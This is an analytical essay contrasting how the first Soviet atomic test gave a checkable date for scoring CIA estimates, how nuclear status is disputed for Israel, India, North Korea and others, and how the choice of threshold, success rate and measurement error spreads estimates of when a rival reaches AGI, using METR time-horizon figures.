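# Why a Rival's Nuclear Test Has a Date and a Rival's Arrival at AGI Does Not

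## What the first Soviet nuclear test settled

From 1946 to 1949, American intelligence analysts tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union exploded one on 29 August 1949, and after that anyone could compare an old estimate with the actual date and see how far off it had been. People now try to estimate when whichever country or company is behind will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed event that would mark a rival's arrival at AGI, so people who make or rely on these estimates have no comparable date to check them against.

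"Having the bomb" is a milestone, a named state of affairs whose arrival people treat as an event with a date. Nobody in Washington could inspect the Soviet arsenal to see whether the milestone had been reached, so they needed an indicator, an observable sign of something they couldn't observe directly. A test explosion served as one. When the thing in question grows by degrees, like the range of a country's missiles, someone must also choose a threshold, the level at which the milestone counts as reached. To resolve a forecast, people also need resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether it came true and when. The estimates of the 1940s had no such rules, but this hardly mattered.

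### The estimates, 1946 to 1949

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical branch of the CIA and its predecessor, was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Steury (2005) traces its estimates from start to finish in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. On 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on Soviet weapons, ORE's analysts wrote that the Soviet Union would probably bring a bomb to the production stage between 1950 and 1953. They had very little evidence and called any such projection educated guesswork at best. By 15 December 1947, they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not do so before 1951.

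The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948), a memo to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Later estimates kept both dates. The analysts expected the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to hold at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, and as many as 50 if it came in 1950.

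Better evidence did not change the estimated dates. A State Department note circulated with the July 1949 estimate described it as the first based on reliable intelligence, and earlier ones as educated guesses. American intelligence now had proof that the Soviets were making heavy water on a large scale for reactors that produce plutonium, and signs of a finished plant that appeared to be for extracting the plutonium. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But the analysts could not rule out graphite reactors, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. The note adds that because military planners used these estimates and preferred to be safe, the analysts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The first Soviet test still came before the estimate's earliest date.

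ORE gave the same projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion. It repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, attributes this to ORE's analysts having little contact with scientific intelligence. Also on 20 September, a panel of leading US weapons scientists wrote to the Air Force chief of staff to support the finding that the Soviets had set off a bomb.

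Much of the error came from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. ORE's analysts believed, from prewar geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little usable ore, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge with the timetable of the American wartime project. Steury finds it incredible in hindsight that they made so little of reports from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. From December 1946 the source described the production of exceptionally pure calcium, which in such amounts had no use except in making uranium metal. By January 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In a paper of 1 June 1947, the analysts recognized that this pointed to two reactors for making plutonium, but they discounted it because the known ore reserves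 could not supply them. In the same paper they gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

They also did not know how much the Soviets had learned from spies inside the American project. Burr estimates that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two, which explains only part of the error. Even with a two-year delay, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in the summer of 1951, about two years before the estimated date of mid-1953.

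### How the Air Force found the explosion

In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. An explosion shakes the ground, makes a noise and throws up radioactive dust. The Americans tried to detect all three from their own bombs during the Sandstone tests in the Pacific in 1948. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) describes mostly poor results. Seismometers more than 500 miles away missed the largest shot. Acoustic sensors picked up an 18-kiloton bomb, about the size of the first Soviet bomb, at no more than a thousand miles. Collecting dust worked much better, and planes flying from the Azores, halfway round the world, gathered some. So the air force fitted weather planes with filters and sent them on regular runs between Japan, Alaska and the North Pole, downwind of the Soviet Union. The flights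 had become routine only by the spring of 1949.

On 3 September, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper to the air for three hours at 18,000 feet. Technicians on the ground measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on it, and 153 on a second paper from the same flight. Anything over 50 set off an alert. The Air Force had lowered that threshold from 100 on 1 August, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's classified journal. Under the old threshold, only the second paper would have set off an alert. The previous 111 alerts had all come from natural causes such as volcanoes and earthquakes. A chart left over from Friday's briefing in the Washington data centre still showed 1953 as the most likely year for a first Soviet test.

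The filters went to Tracerlab, a private company with a laboratory in Berkeley, California, whose chemists looked for what Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006) calls radioactive birthdays, the dates on which radioactive elements formed. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces a mixture of these elements in known proportions, and each then decays at its own fixed rate. Molybdenum-99 loses half its activity in under three days and barium-140 in about thirteen, so a week after an explosion the ratio of the first to the second has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. A chemist can measure that ratio and calculate when the elements formed. If several pairs of elements give the same date, the material formed at one moment, as it does in a bomb. A reactor makes the same elements over weeks or months, so different pairs give different dates.

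Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 a.m. on 7 September to report barium and cerium, and again before 9 a.m. to report molybdenum, all in amounts far too large for a natural source. Not everyone was convinced at once. Two days later Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, gave Truman four possible explanations in the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949). They were an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano (one had erupted north of Japan on 2 September), gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford that had blown out to sea and back, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. The possibility of a Soviet accident was a particular problem because it too would have put fission products into the air, but would not have meant that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

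Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 extra missions and collected over 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. On 10 September the Americans warned the British that the air mass was about to pass north of Scotland. The British sent up their own planes, whose filters caught roughly twenty times the most radioactivity they had ever caught from a Sandstone bomb. Burr points out that without the warning they would not have flown until 14 September and might have missed the air mass. The US Navy, which had been collecting rainwater since April to look for fallout, analysed the rain that fell on Washington on 13 September. Its scientists dated the material to no earlier than 24 August and judged that it probably came from a plutonium bomb. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos analysed a separate sample and found fission products that were probably a month old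 or less.

Meteorologists traced the air backwards across the Soviet Union to find where the cloud had started and to check when. They had no wind readings from there, so they used a theoretical wind calculated from air pressure and the earth's rotation, which could be wrong by a quarter either way. The Air Force's detection office and the Weather Bureau still reached similar dates, 27 to 30 August and 27 to 29 August respectively. Sources disagree about whether the Americans identified the right day within those ranges. *Invention & Technology* credits Tracerlab with midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour before the true moment, while Gordin writes that the Americans believed until the mid-1950s that the day was the 27th. The two-day difference made no difference to judging an estimate that had missed by years. A later search of the acoustic records found faint signals at two stations,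 which analysts used to fix the place as Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the time to within about ten minutes.

In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", but he gave no closer date. Notes by an aide named Elsey, filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), give two reasons why Truman had held the news back: he wanted to be sure, and the British were about to devalue the pound, which made for two shocks at once. Anyone who dated the Soviet test by the announcement would have placed it 25 days late, partly because of the devaluation.

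### Scoring the estimates

The arithmetic is easy because the date of the explosion is known. In the table, "mid-1953" means 1 July 1953, and a year given alone means 1 January of that year.

| Estimate | What the analysts expected | Distance from 29 August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months, to the near end of the range |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest | 4 months |
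| December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | 1 year 4 months; 3 years 4 months |
| July 1948, repeated until September 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probably | 10 months; 3 years 10 months |

The first estimate was the most accurate, though it rested on the least evidence. Steury writes that ORE's projections became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts worked on them. In July 1948 they expected a wait of about five years, but the actual wait was under fourteen months.

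The last row holds two different kinds of error. Mid-1953 was a best guess, which can miss without anyone having reasoned badly, and it was off by forty-six months. Mid-1950 was a limit, and the Soviets tested ten months before it. The second error is smaller but may well be the worse failure, because planners were told they had practically nothing to fear before that date. Defending the agency before Congress, Hillenkoetter spoke of an error of a few months, which is roughly right for the limit but badly wrong for the best guess.

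Both figures are also minimums. The analysts had estimated when the Soviets would "produce" or "complete" a bomb, and a state completes its bomb some time before it explodes it. The test shows only that the Soviets had one by 29 August 1949, and an earlier completion date would make the errors in the estimates larger.

The date of the test also made it possible to grade earlier forecasts. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996), in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall that in April 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, both thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb, while naval intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest year. All these estimates were too late, with Groves and Oppenheimer furthest off. The British Joint Intelligence Committee's forecast is harder to grade because its wording is ambiguous.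 Steury reports that in July 1948 the committee forecast a Soviet bomb "by January 1951", which was correct if read literally but sixteen months late if read as a best guess.

Because the forecast had clearly failed, it was also possible to look for the cause. Before the test, complaints about ORE's handling of science had been general. On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" and blamed a specific premise, the reliance on prewar geology to estimate Soviet uranium.

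### Why the explosion could settle the matter

A historian relying only on Soviet statements would have had to date the first Soviet bomb test to 1947 or January 1949, or conclude that there had been no test. According to Burr, the Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own programme, and they did not know that Washington had any means of detecting it. Two days after Truman's announcement, the news agency TASS replied with a statement that newspapers around the world printed. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*, TASS said that the building of canals, mines and power stations all over the country required a lot of blasting, and that the Soviet Union had held the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. The English text also dated possession of the weapon itself to 1947, while the Russian text put it in the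 present tense. *Russia and the Atomic Bomb*, in the Greymouth Evening Star of 26 September 1949, reported a Soviet political adviser in Berlin as saying that the experiments had reached a decisive stage that January.

Some of those dates may have had some basis, because a bomb is built gradually. Ore has to be mined, reactors started and plutonium extracted, and each step has its own date. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written in October, inferred from the explosion that a Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. One could argue that the Soviet Union "had the bomb" from around then, though it had not yet exploded one. The explosion made that argument unnecessary because it had no such stages. In the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russians Have Bomb* (1949), Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,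 told reporters that uranium or plutonium will not explode until a critical amount comes together, and that the result is then a bomb on the scale of Hiroshima. On his account, no smaller atomic explosion could have counted as halfway. Years of work thus led to a single event, at seven in the morning local time.

People also agreed on what the test meant, including rivals and doubters. The British scientists quoted by the New Zealand Press Association were willing to consider the story about blasting, but said it made no difference, because a country that can blast a canal with atomic energy can make an atomic bomb. Hillenkoetter and his critics in Congress disagreed about how bad the estimate had been, but both sides measured it from the same explosion. This agreement is easy to overlook because it took no effort in 1949. Some later nuclear programmes never produced a clear test.

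The measurements supported each other, though they were not fully independent. The British flew because the Americans had told them to look, and Gordin notes that the Air Force based its conclusion on its own filters and Tracerlab's chemistry, and attached the Navy's and the British results almost as an afterthought. Still, different teams had collected debris from the same cloud, in air and in rainwater, over two oceans, and had analyzed it in separate laboratories. A mistake at Tracerlab would not explain the plutonium in the Navy's rainwater. That plutonium also later settled whether the debris came from a reactor accident, since Northrup and Rock report that its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion.

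The filters allowed the Americans to date the explosion. It was the first Soviet test, but as Gordin points out, the Americans did not know that in September 1949. Officials in Washington nevertheless dismissed the Soviet claim to have had the bomb in 1947, insisting that their equipment would have detected any earlier explosion. The equipment could not support that claim, because the regular flights had begun only in the spring of 1949 and the Air Force had no working detection system in 1947.

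## Where nuclear tests are also an unclear marker

Having the bomb was close to a binary matter for the Soviet Union, which first tested one in August 1949, but several later programmes fit that description badly. Israel has probably had nuclear weapons for half a century without openly testing one, and India tested a device in 1974 but did not start building weapons until more than a decade later.

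Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, treats the question as a problem of measurement. He uses a procedure from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, in which the analyst defines the concept, chooses an indicator for it, and then scores real cases. Strange results are a reason to revise the indicator, or even the concept.

Hymans agrees with those who see a sharp line between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. States move towards a bomb step by step, but he thinks even a small arsenal changes a country's position in the world so much that one of those steps should be singled out. He points out that scholars argue at length about why states "go nuclear", while nobody asks why they "go aircraft carrier". The difficulty is choosing an indicator that shows when a state has taken that step.

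### The test as an indicator

Hymans gives three reasons for using a state's first test as a marker. The test resembles what it marks, since both are sudden shows of power. It is hard to dispute, because it releases several kilotons of energy in an instant. And diplomats already use it. Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement by which most countries gave up nuclear weapons, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five countries meet that definition, and countries that first tested after that date can never meet it.

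A state that has tested a bomb may not yet have a usable arsenal. After its tests of May 1998, India needed at least another year before it could claim even a force it could assemble in an emergency. Hymans compares this position to a fountain pen with ink but no nib. A state can also build a bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one of that type, although it had tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico three weeks earlier. An analyst who relies on tests may therefore count some states as nuclear powers too early and miss others entirely.

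Nuclear tests are hard to dispute mainly when they are big. There is no agreed minimum yield, and Hymans writes that experts have tended to doubt tests below about 6 kilotons. Experts also disagree about the yields themselves. Hymans puts India's 1974 explosion at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, while *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* lists it at 12.

A nuclear test is also not always public. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had conducted a secret test on 22 June 2020 and had used "decoupling", a way of weakening the seismic signal, to hide it. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* quotes the statement. China has been a nuclear power since 1964, so its nuclear status does not depend on the allegation. But if the allegation is right, a state can explode a small device and the public may not hear of it for more than five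 years, contrary to Hymans's view in 2010 that modern sensors had made secret testing impossible.

### Counting fissile material instead

Some analysts therefore prefer an earlier marker, the moment when a state has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

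Hymans traces the argument for this marker to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote with two co-authors in 1979 that a government able to use a nuclear explosive within days or hours in effect has one. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, took a similar view in 2004, answering "What's the difference?" when a journalist pressed him on whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only into weapon-grade material.

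The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that the figures are neither a minimum nor a recipe. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If a reactor gives a state 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, the state reaches the American figure after eight months and the IAEA's 8 kilograms after sixteen. The IAEA can't easily switch to the lower figure, because its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for the extra visits.

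Hymans thinks this marker is worse than the test. Outsiders can rarely see how much material a state has, so they have to guess, and politicians can push the guess in the direction they want. Turning the material into a working weapon is also harder than Wohlstetter's argument assumes, for organisational as well as technical reasons. Hymans also worries that a lower bar would change how states behave. Japan has enough plutonium to count as a nuclear weapon state by this standard, and its leaders might come to accept the label without having decided to become one.

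### North Korea, 1983 to 2009

His main evidence is the American record on North Korea. In 1983 the CIA wrote that it had no basis for believing that North Korea had the facilities or materials to "develop and test" nuclear weapons. In November 1993 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, gave a better than even chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons, although it had not tested any. The agencies believed that the country had secretly extracted enough plutonium for a bomb and meant to use it for one. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

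Later statements left out the "better than even". In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had one and possibly two weapons, and that this had been the American assessment since the early 1990s. *North Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Wampler, 2003) collects the CIA papers from 1983 and 2002. A few months later the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* (2003) described North Korea as apparently the world's ninth nuclear power. In 2005 James Kelly, who had just left the State Department, said he had never worried about a North Korean test because it "would just tell us what we already know".

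North Korea tested a device on 9 October 2006. A week later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) confirmed from radioactive debris in the air that the explosion was nuclear, and put its yield at less than a kiloton. Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, found the public evidence consistent with this. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* puts the yield at 0.5 to 0.9 kilotons, compared with about 9 to 60 kilotons for the first tests of seven other states.

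Hymans concludes that North Korea was still a non-nuclear state in 2006, despite its efforts to build a bomb, and that two American presidents had based their policy on a gross overestimate. The test alone doesn't quite prove this. A device that fizzled in 2006 is weak evidence about what North Korea had in 1993, and even half a kiloton is in the range of small battlefield warheads the United States once kept. Better evidence came in May 2008, when North Korea handed over some 18,000 pages of technical documents. According to reports Hymans cites, North Korea had taken no plutonium out of its reactor before 1992. If the documents are genuine, and he thinks they would be very hard to fake, then the 1993 estimate was wrong even by its own marker, because the analysts had credited North Korea with plutonium it didn't have and treated that plutonium as equivalent to a bomb.

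North Korea's second test, in May 2009, made the date less clear. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) estimated a yield of a few kilotons but said only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear. Anyone dating North Korea's bomb by a test therefore has to choose between the first explosion, which was confirmed as nuclear but mostly failed, and a bigger one that American intelligence could not initially confirm was nuclear.

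### Hymans's conclusion and the replies to it

Hymans would keep the test as the basic marker and make an exception only given direct and incontrovertible evidence that a state has put untested weapons into service. If the armed forces run a programme and have a significant quantity of nuclear material, he would still call the state non-nuclear but add an asterisk to show lower confidence.

The asterisk rests on a theory that programmes under military control are more likely to skip testing. A state that doesn't test leaves its rivals uncertain, which suits a surprise attack, and Hymans argues that soldiers favour offensive plans more than civilians do. He counts ten states that have tested a device or fielded untested weapons. All four programmes outside military control tested first. Of the six under military control, three tested first, or four if South Africa secretly tested in 1979.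 This is thin support for the theory, because if three of the ten states had skipped the test purely by chance, all three would have been among the six military programmes one time in six.

Shire (2010) made a similar complaint in a letter to the same journal, *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis*. She agreed with Hymans that the test should stay and liked the asterisk, but thought ten countries too few to support the theory. She also doubted that anyone could apply it to Iran, where a civilian agency ran uranium enrichment and the Revolutionary Guards were involved in everything sensitive. Hymans had called Israel's path unique and unattractive to others, but Shire thought it might well attract Iran, since an untested bomb could bring regional power without the isolation or war that a test would bring. If she is right, the test is a poorer marker in the cases that intelligence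 agencies worry about most. People also use the rival marker, a significant quantity, loosely. Shire describes it as usually meaning enough material for several bombs, while the IAEA means enough for one.

In *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, Hamidi (2025) objects to both markers. She separates a state's capability, meaning the technology it possesses, from its status, meaning whether others recognise it as nuclear. A state can have one without the other. Iran's president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared his country a "nuclear state" in 2006 because it could enrich uranium, and North Korea's foreign minister announced in February 2005 that his country had manufactured nuclear weapons, a year and a half before its first test. Israel has nuclear weapons but keeps a non-nuclear status, with American help. The distinction explains a good deal about diplomacy but helps little with scoring an intelligence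 estimate, because the analysts of the 1940s were trying to predict what the Soviet Union would be able to do, not whether others would recognise it as nuclear.

### India, Israel and South Africa

India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, goes by a state's first test, which gives 1974 for India. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, go by when a state had all the components ready to assemble, which gives 1988. Itty Abraham, whom Hamidi discusses, prefers about 1986, when he thinks India could have used nuclear weapons in a war. India declared itself a nuclear weapon state with its 1998 tests. A 1970 prediction that India would have the bomb by 1980 was therefore right by Wellerstein's date, but six to eighteen years too early by the other three.

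Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test. Jo and Gartzke date its nuclear weapons to 1966 but admit that the date "remains controversial". They note that the historian Avner Cohen, who interviewed people from the programme, dates the first device to 1967 and deployment to 1969. Hymans thinks Israel has probably had operational weapons since 1973, and perhaps since 1967.

In 1977, before South Africa had made any highly enriched uranium, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered its test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. South Africa gave up the test but continued its weapons program. By Jo and Gartzke's account, it had its first weapon in 1979, built more during the 1980s, and had none left when it joined the NPT in July 1991. An analyst who waited for a confirmed test would have missed the entire arsenal.

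In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic, and American officials argued over whether it was a nuclear test or a meteoroid. Hamidi calls it an Israeli test in one passage and an alleged test in another. Hymans mentions some indication that Israel and South Africa tested together in the 1970s. If they did, he writes, Israel is no longer an exception, and the case for giving up the test as a marker largely fails.

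| State | First acknowledged test | Other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | none | 1966 (Jo and Gartzke); 1967 or 1969 (Cohen); probably 1973 (Hymans) |
| India | 1974 | about 1986 (Abraham); 1988 (Jo and Gartzke); 1998 (India's declaration) |
| South Africa | none | 1979 (Jo and Gartzke) |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1987 (Jo and Gartzke) |
| North Korea | 2006 | early 1990s (CIA in 2002); 2005 (North Korea's declaration) |

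The date for Pakistan in the last column is the year its leading bomb scientist, A. Q. Khan, strongly hinted that it had the capability. Bleek (2017) compiled a set of such dates in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, hoping researchers would agree on them, but he still had to list plausible alternatives and note where he disagreed with other scholars.

### Two dates for the Soviet hydrogen bomb

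Accounts disagree about which Soviet test was the first of a hydrogen bomb, though nobody disputes the tests themselves. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a fission bomb wrapped in layers of fusion fuel. It yielded 400 kilotons, many times more than the 1949 bomb, but the design could not be scaled up to a megaton. On 22 November 1955 the Soviets dropped a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion set off a separate fusion stage. It yielded 1.6 megatons, reduced from a design yield of 3 megatons. Some accounts call the 1953 device the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb, while others call it a boosted fission bomb and reserve the title for the 1955 bomb.

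How far the Soviets were behind depends on which of their tests counts as their first hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a two-stage device in November 1952. The Soviet lag is nine months if measured to their 1953 test and three years if measured to their 1955 test. If a hydrogen bomb has to be a two-stage weapon dropped from an aircraft, the Soviets weren't behind, because their 1955 test was the first of that kind. Better sensors would not settle this, because each explosion is already dated to the day and people disagree about what counts as a hydrogen bomb.

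### States that stop just short

Some states get close to a bomb and stay there. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. It offers this definition because analysts do not clearly agree on what the threshold is or how to measure it.

One approach is to watch for a telltale activity, such as preparing a test, but this gives poor results. South Africa prepared a test but went on to build weapons without carrying it out, and Brazil dug two test shafts, sealed one in 1990 and never acquired a weapon. The other approach is to add up capabilities. Levite and Dalton list five: fissile material, a warhead, a means of delivery, armed forces able to handle the weapons, and a political strategy for holding back while staying ready. In practice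 people mostly measure fissile material because it is the easiest to count, and this can badly mislead them. A state may have plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but no usable warhead, or a finished warhead design but not the uranium.

Levite and Dalton expect even honest, well-informed people to disagree. Scientists inside a programme may promise too much, as Iraq's did to Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts tend to judge a programme by how their own country developed nuclear weapons decades earlier, as the CIA's analysts did to fill gaps in their estimates of the Soviet programme.

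An estimate that a state is three months from a bomb can be checked only if its leaders decide to build one. Levite and Dalton's definition also requires that the state intend to reach the threshold. They think Japan could probably build weapons within months, but they see little public evidence that it has active plans to, so a country with the same equipment and different intentions would get a different label.

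### How much of the contrast with AI survives

A nuclear weapons programme has a sharp date only because people choose a particular indicator, such as a first test, to mark it. In this respect, a rival's progress towards AGI is less unusual than it first seems. The dates given for when India became a nuclear power range from 1974 to 1998, a spread about six times as large as the CIA's error in predicting the first Soviet bomb.

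A nuclear test is still easier to date than AGI. Once people agree to go by the first test, the explosion sets the date, and American intelligence confirmed even North Korea's weak one within a week. Analysts can date AGI to the day a model reaches a certain level of performance, but they choose the level, and a slightly higher one would give a later date. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is the most similar nuclear case, but even there the disagreement is over which of two known explosions counts.

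The contrast between nuclear tests and AGI is strongest for a state that tests early, with a large yield, while its rivals are watching, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. It is much weaker for a state that hides its arsenal, as Israel does, or stops just short of building a weapon. A company or country that keeps its best AI model unreleased would be more like Israel than the Soviet Union.

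## How a gradual capability produces many arrival dates

Suppose a single number, C(t), could measure the capability of a country's best AI model at time t. If θ is the threshold for AGI, the country's arrival date is the first time at which C(t) ≥ θ.

If capability rises steadily, a higher threshold delays the arrival date by a simple amount:

delay = increase in threshold ÷ growth rate

If a country's score climbs by 2 points a month, two analysts who set their thresholds for AGI at 80 and 90 will disagree by five months about when the country arrived, even if they have the same data and trust it completely. If the score climbs by only half a point a month, they will disagree by twenty months. When the growth rate changes over time, the disagreement is still approximately the difference between the thresholds divided by the growth rate at the time of crossing, as long as that difference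 is small.

A nuclear explosion grows so fast that there is almost no delay between crossing one threshold and the next. A bomb like the first Soviet one releases nearly all its energy in less than a millionth of a second, so it passes 1 kiloton and 10 kilotons at practically the same instant. The choice of threshold matters only when the explosions are weak, as North Korea's first two were. North Korea got the bomb in 2009 if the threshold is 1 kiloton, and at some later test if it is 10 kilotons.

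Some measures of AI grow by doubling. If capability starts at C₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is C₀ × 2^(t/D), and it reaches a threshold θ after D × log₂(θ/C₀) months. Here log₂ means the number of doublings: log₂ 8 is 3, because 1 doubled three times is 8. With two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, subtracting one arrival time from the other cancels the starting point:

delay = D × log₂(θ₂/θ₁)

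Doubling the threshold delays a country's arrival by one doubling time, however advanced the country already is. The delay is the same for a leader and for a rival years behind it, provided both grow at the same rate.

Nobody has a measure that can properly serve as C(t). Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures of AI can put models in rough order but can't show how much better one is than another. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. This problem doesn't change arrival dates, because stretching the scale moves the threshold along with the curve, so they still cross at the same time. But nobody can tell from the scale alone whether two thresholds are close together. A ten-point gap may be small or enormous, and the way to find out is to see how long it takes to close.

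### What a higher success rate costs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure that grows by doubling. This measure, a model's time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers time professionals on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it passes 80%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

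The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that GPT-6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures probably belong to an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) put that model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%.

Two people might agree that a rival has arrived when its models can do 12-hour tasks, but disagree about how reliably the models must do them. The first accepts a 50% success rate, so for that person a rival whose model has these horizons has already arrived. The second requires 80%, so the 80% horizon still has to grow from 70 minutes to 720, a factor of 10.3, or about 3.4 doublings. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, the second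 person's date comes about 13 months after the first's. At a seven-month doubling time, it comes about 24 months after. This calculation assumes that both horizons double at the same pace, and METR finds the two trends very similar.

The 3.4 doublings come from the shape of METR's curve, for which

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 4 is there because an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure. The two horizons therefore differ by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 2/β doublings, and the delay between the two arrival dates is 2D/β. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6. If a model completed every task up to a certain length and failed every longer one, β would be enormous and all success rates would give the same date, much as all yields do in a large explosion.

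Real models are far from that. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To reach 80% on tasks of that length, the model would have to complete some tasks that it now fails every time, because succeeding consistently on the mixed third would only bring it to about two thirds.

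### Redoing the sum with METR's figures

METR has published several estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) found 109 days with its first set of tasks and 89 days with an enlarged set in January. The enlarged set produced a faster trend because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

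The table applies these doubling times to Opus 4.6. The first three rows change the standard, and the others change the measurement. Extending METR's curve gives horizons of about 18 minutes at 90% and about 19 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

| What changes | Doublings | Months, at 89 days | Months, at 109 days | Months, at 7 months |
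|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 3.4 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 90% success instead of 50% | 5.3 | 16 | 19 | 37 |
| 99% success instead of 50% | 11.1 | 33 | 40 | 78 |
| Top instead of bottom of METR's error bar | 3.6 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The error bar on a model's time horizon shifts the arrival date about as much as the choice between 50% and 80% success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of 12 hours. If the threshold is 24 hours at 50% success and the horizon doubles every 89 days, the central estimate implies that models reach the threshold three months after Opus 4.6. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, they reach it more than six months after, and if it was 66 hours, they reached it four months before. So even analysts who agree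 on the standard may put the arrival date almost eleven months apart.

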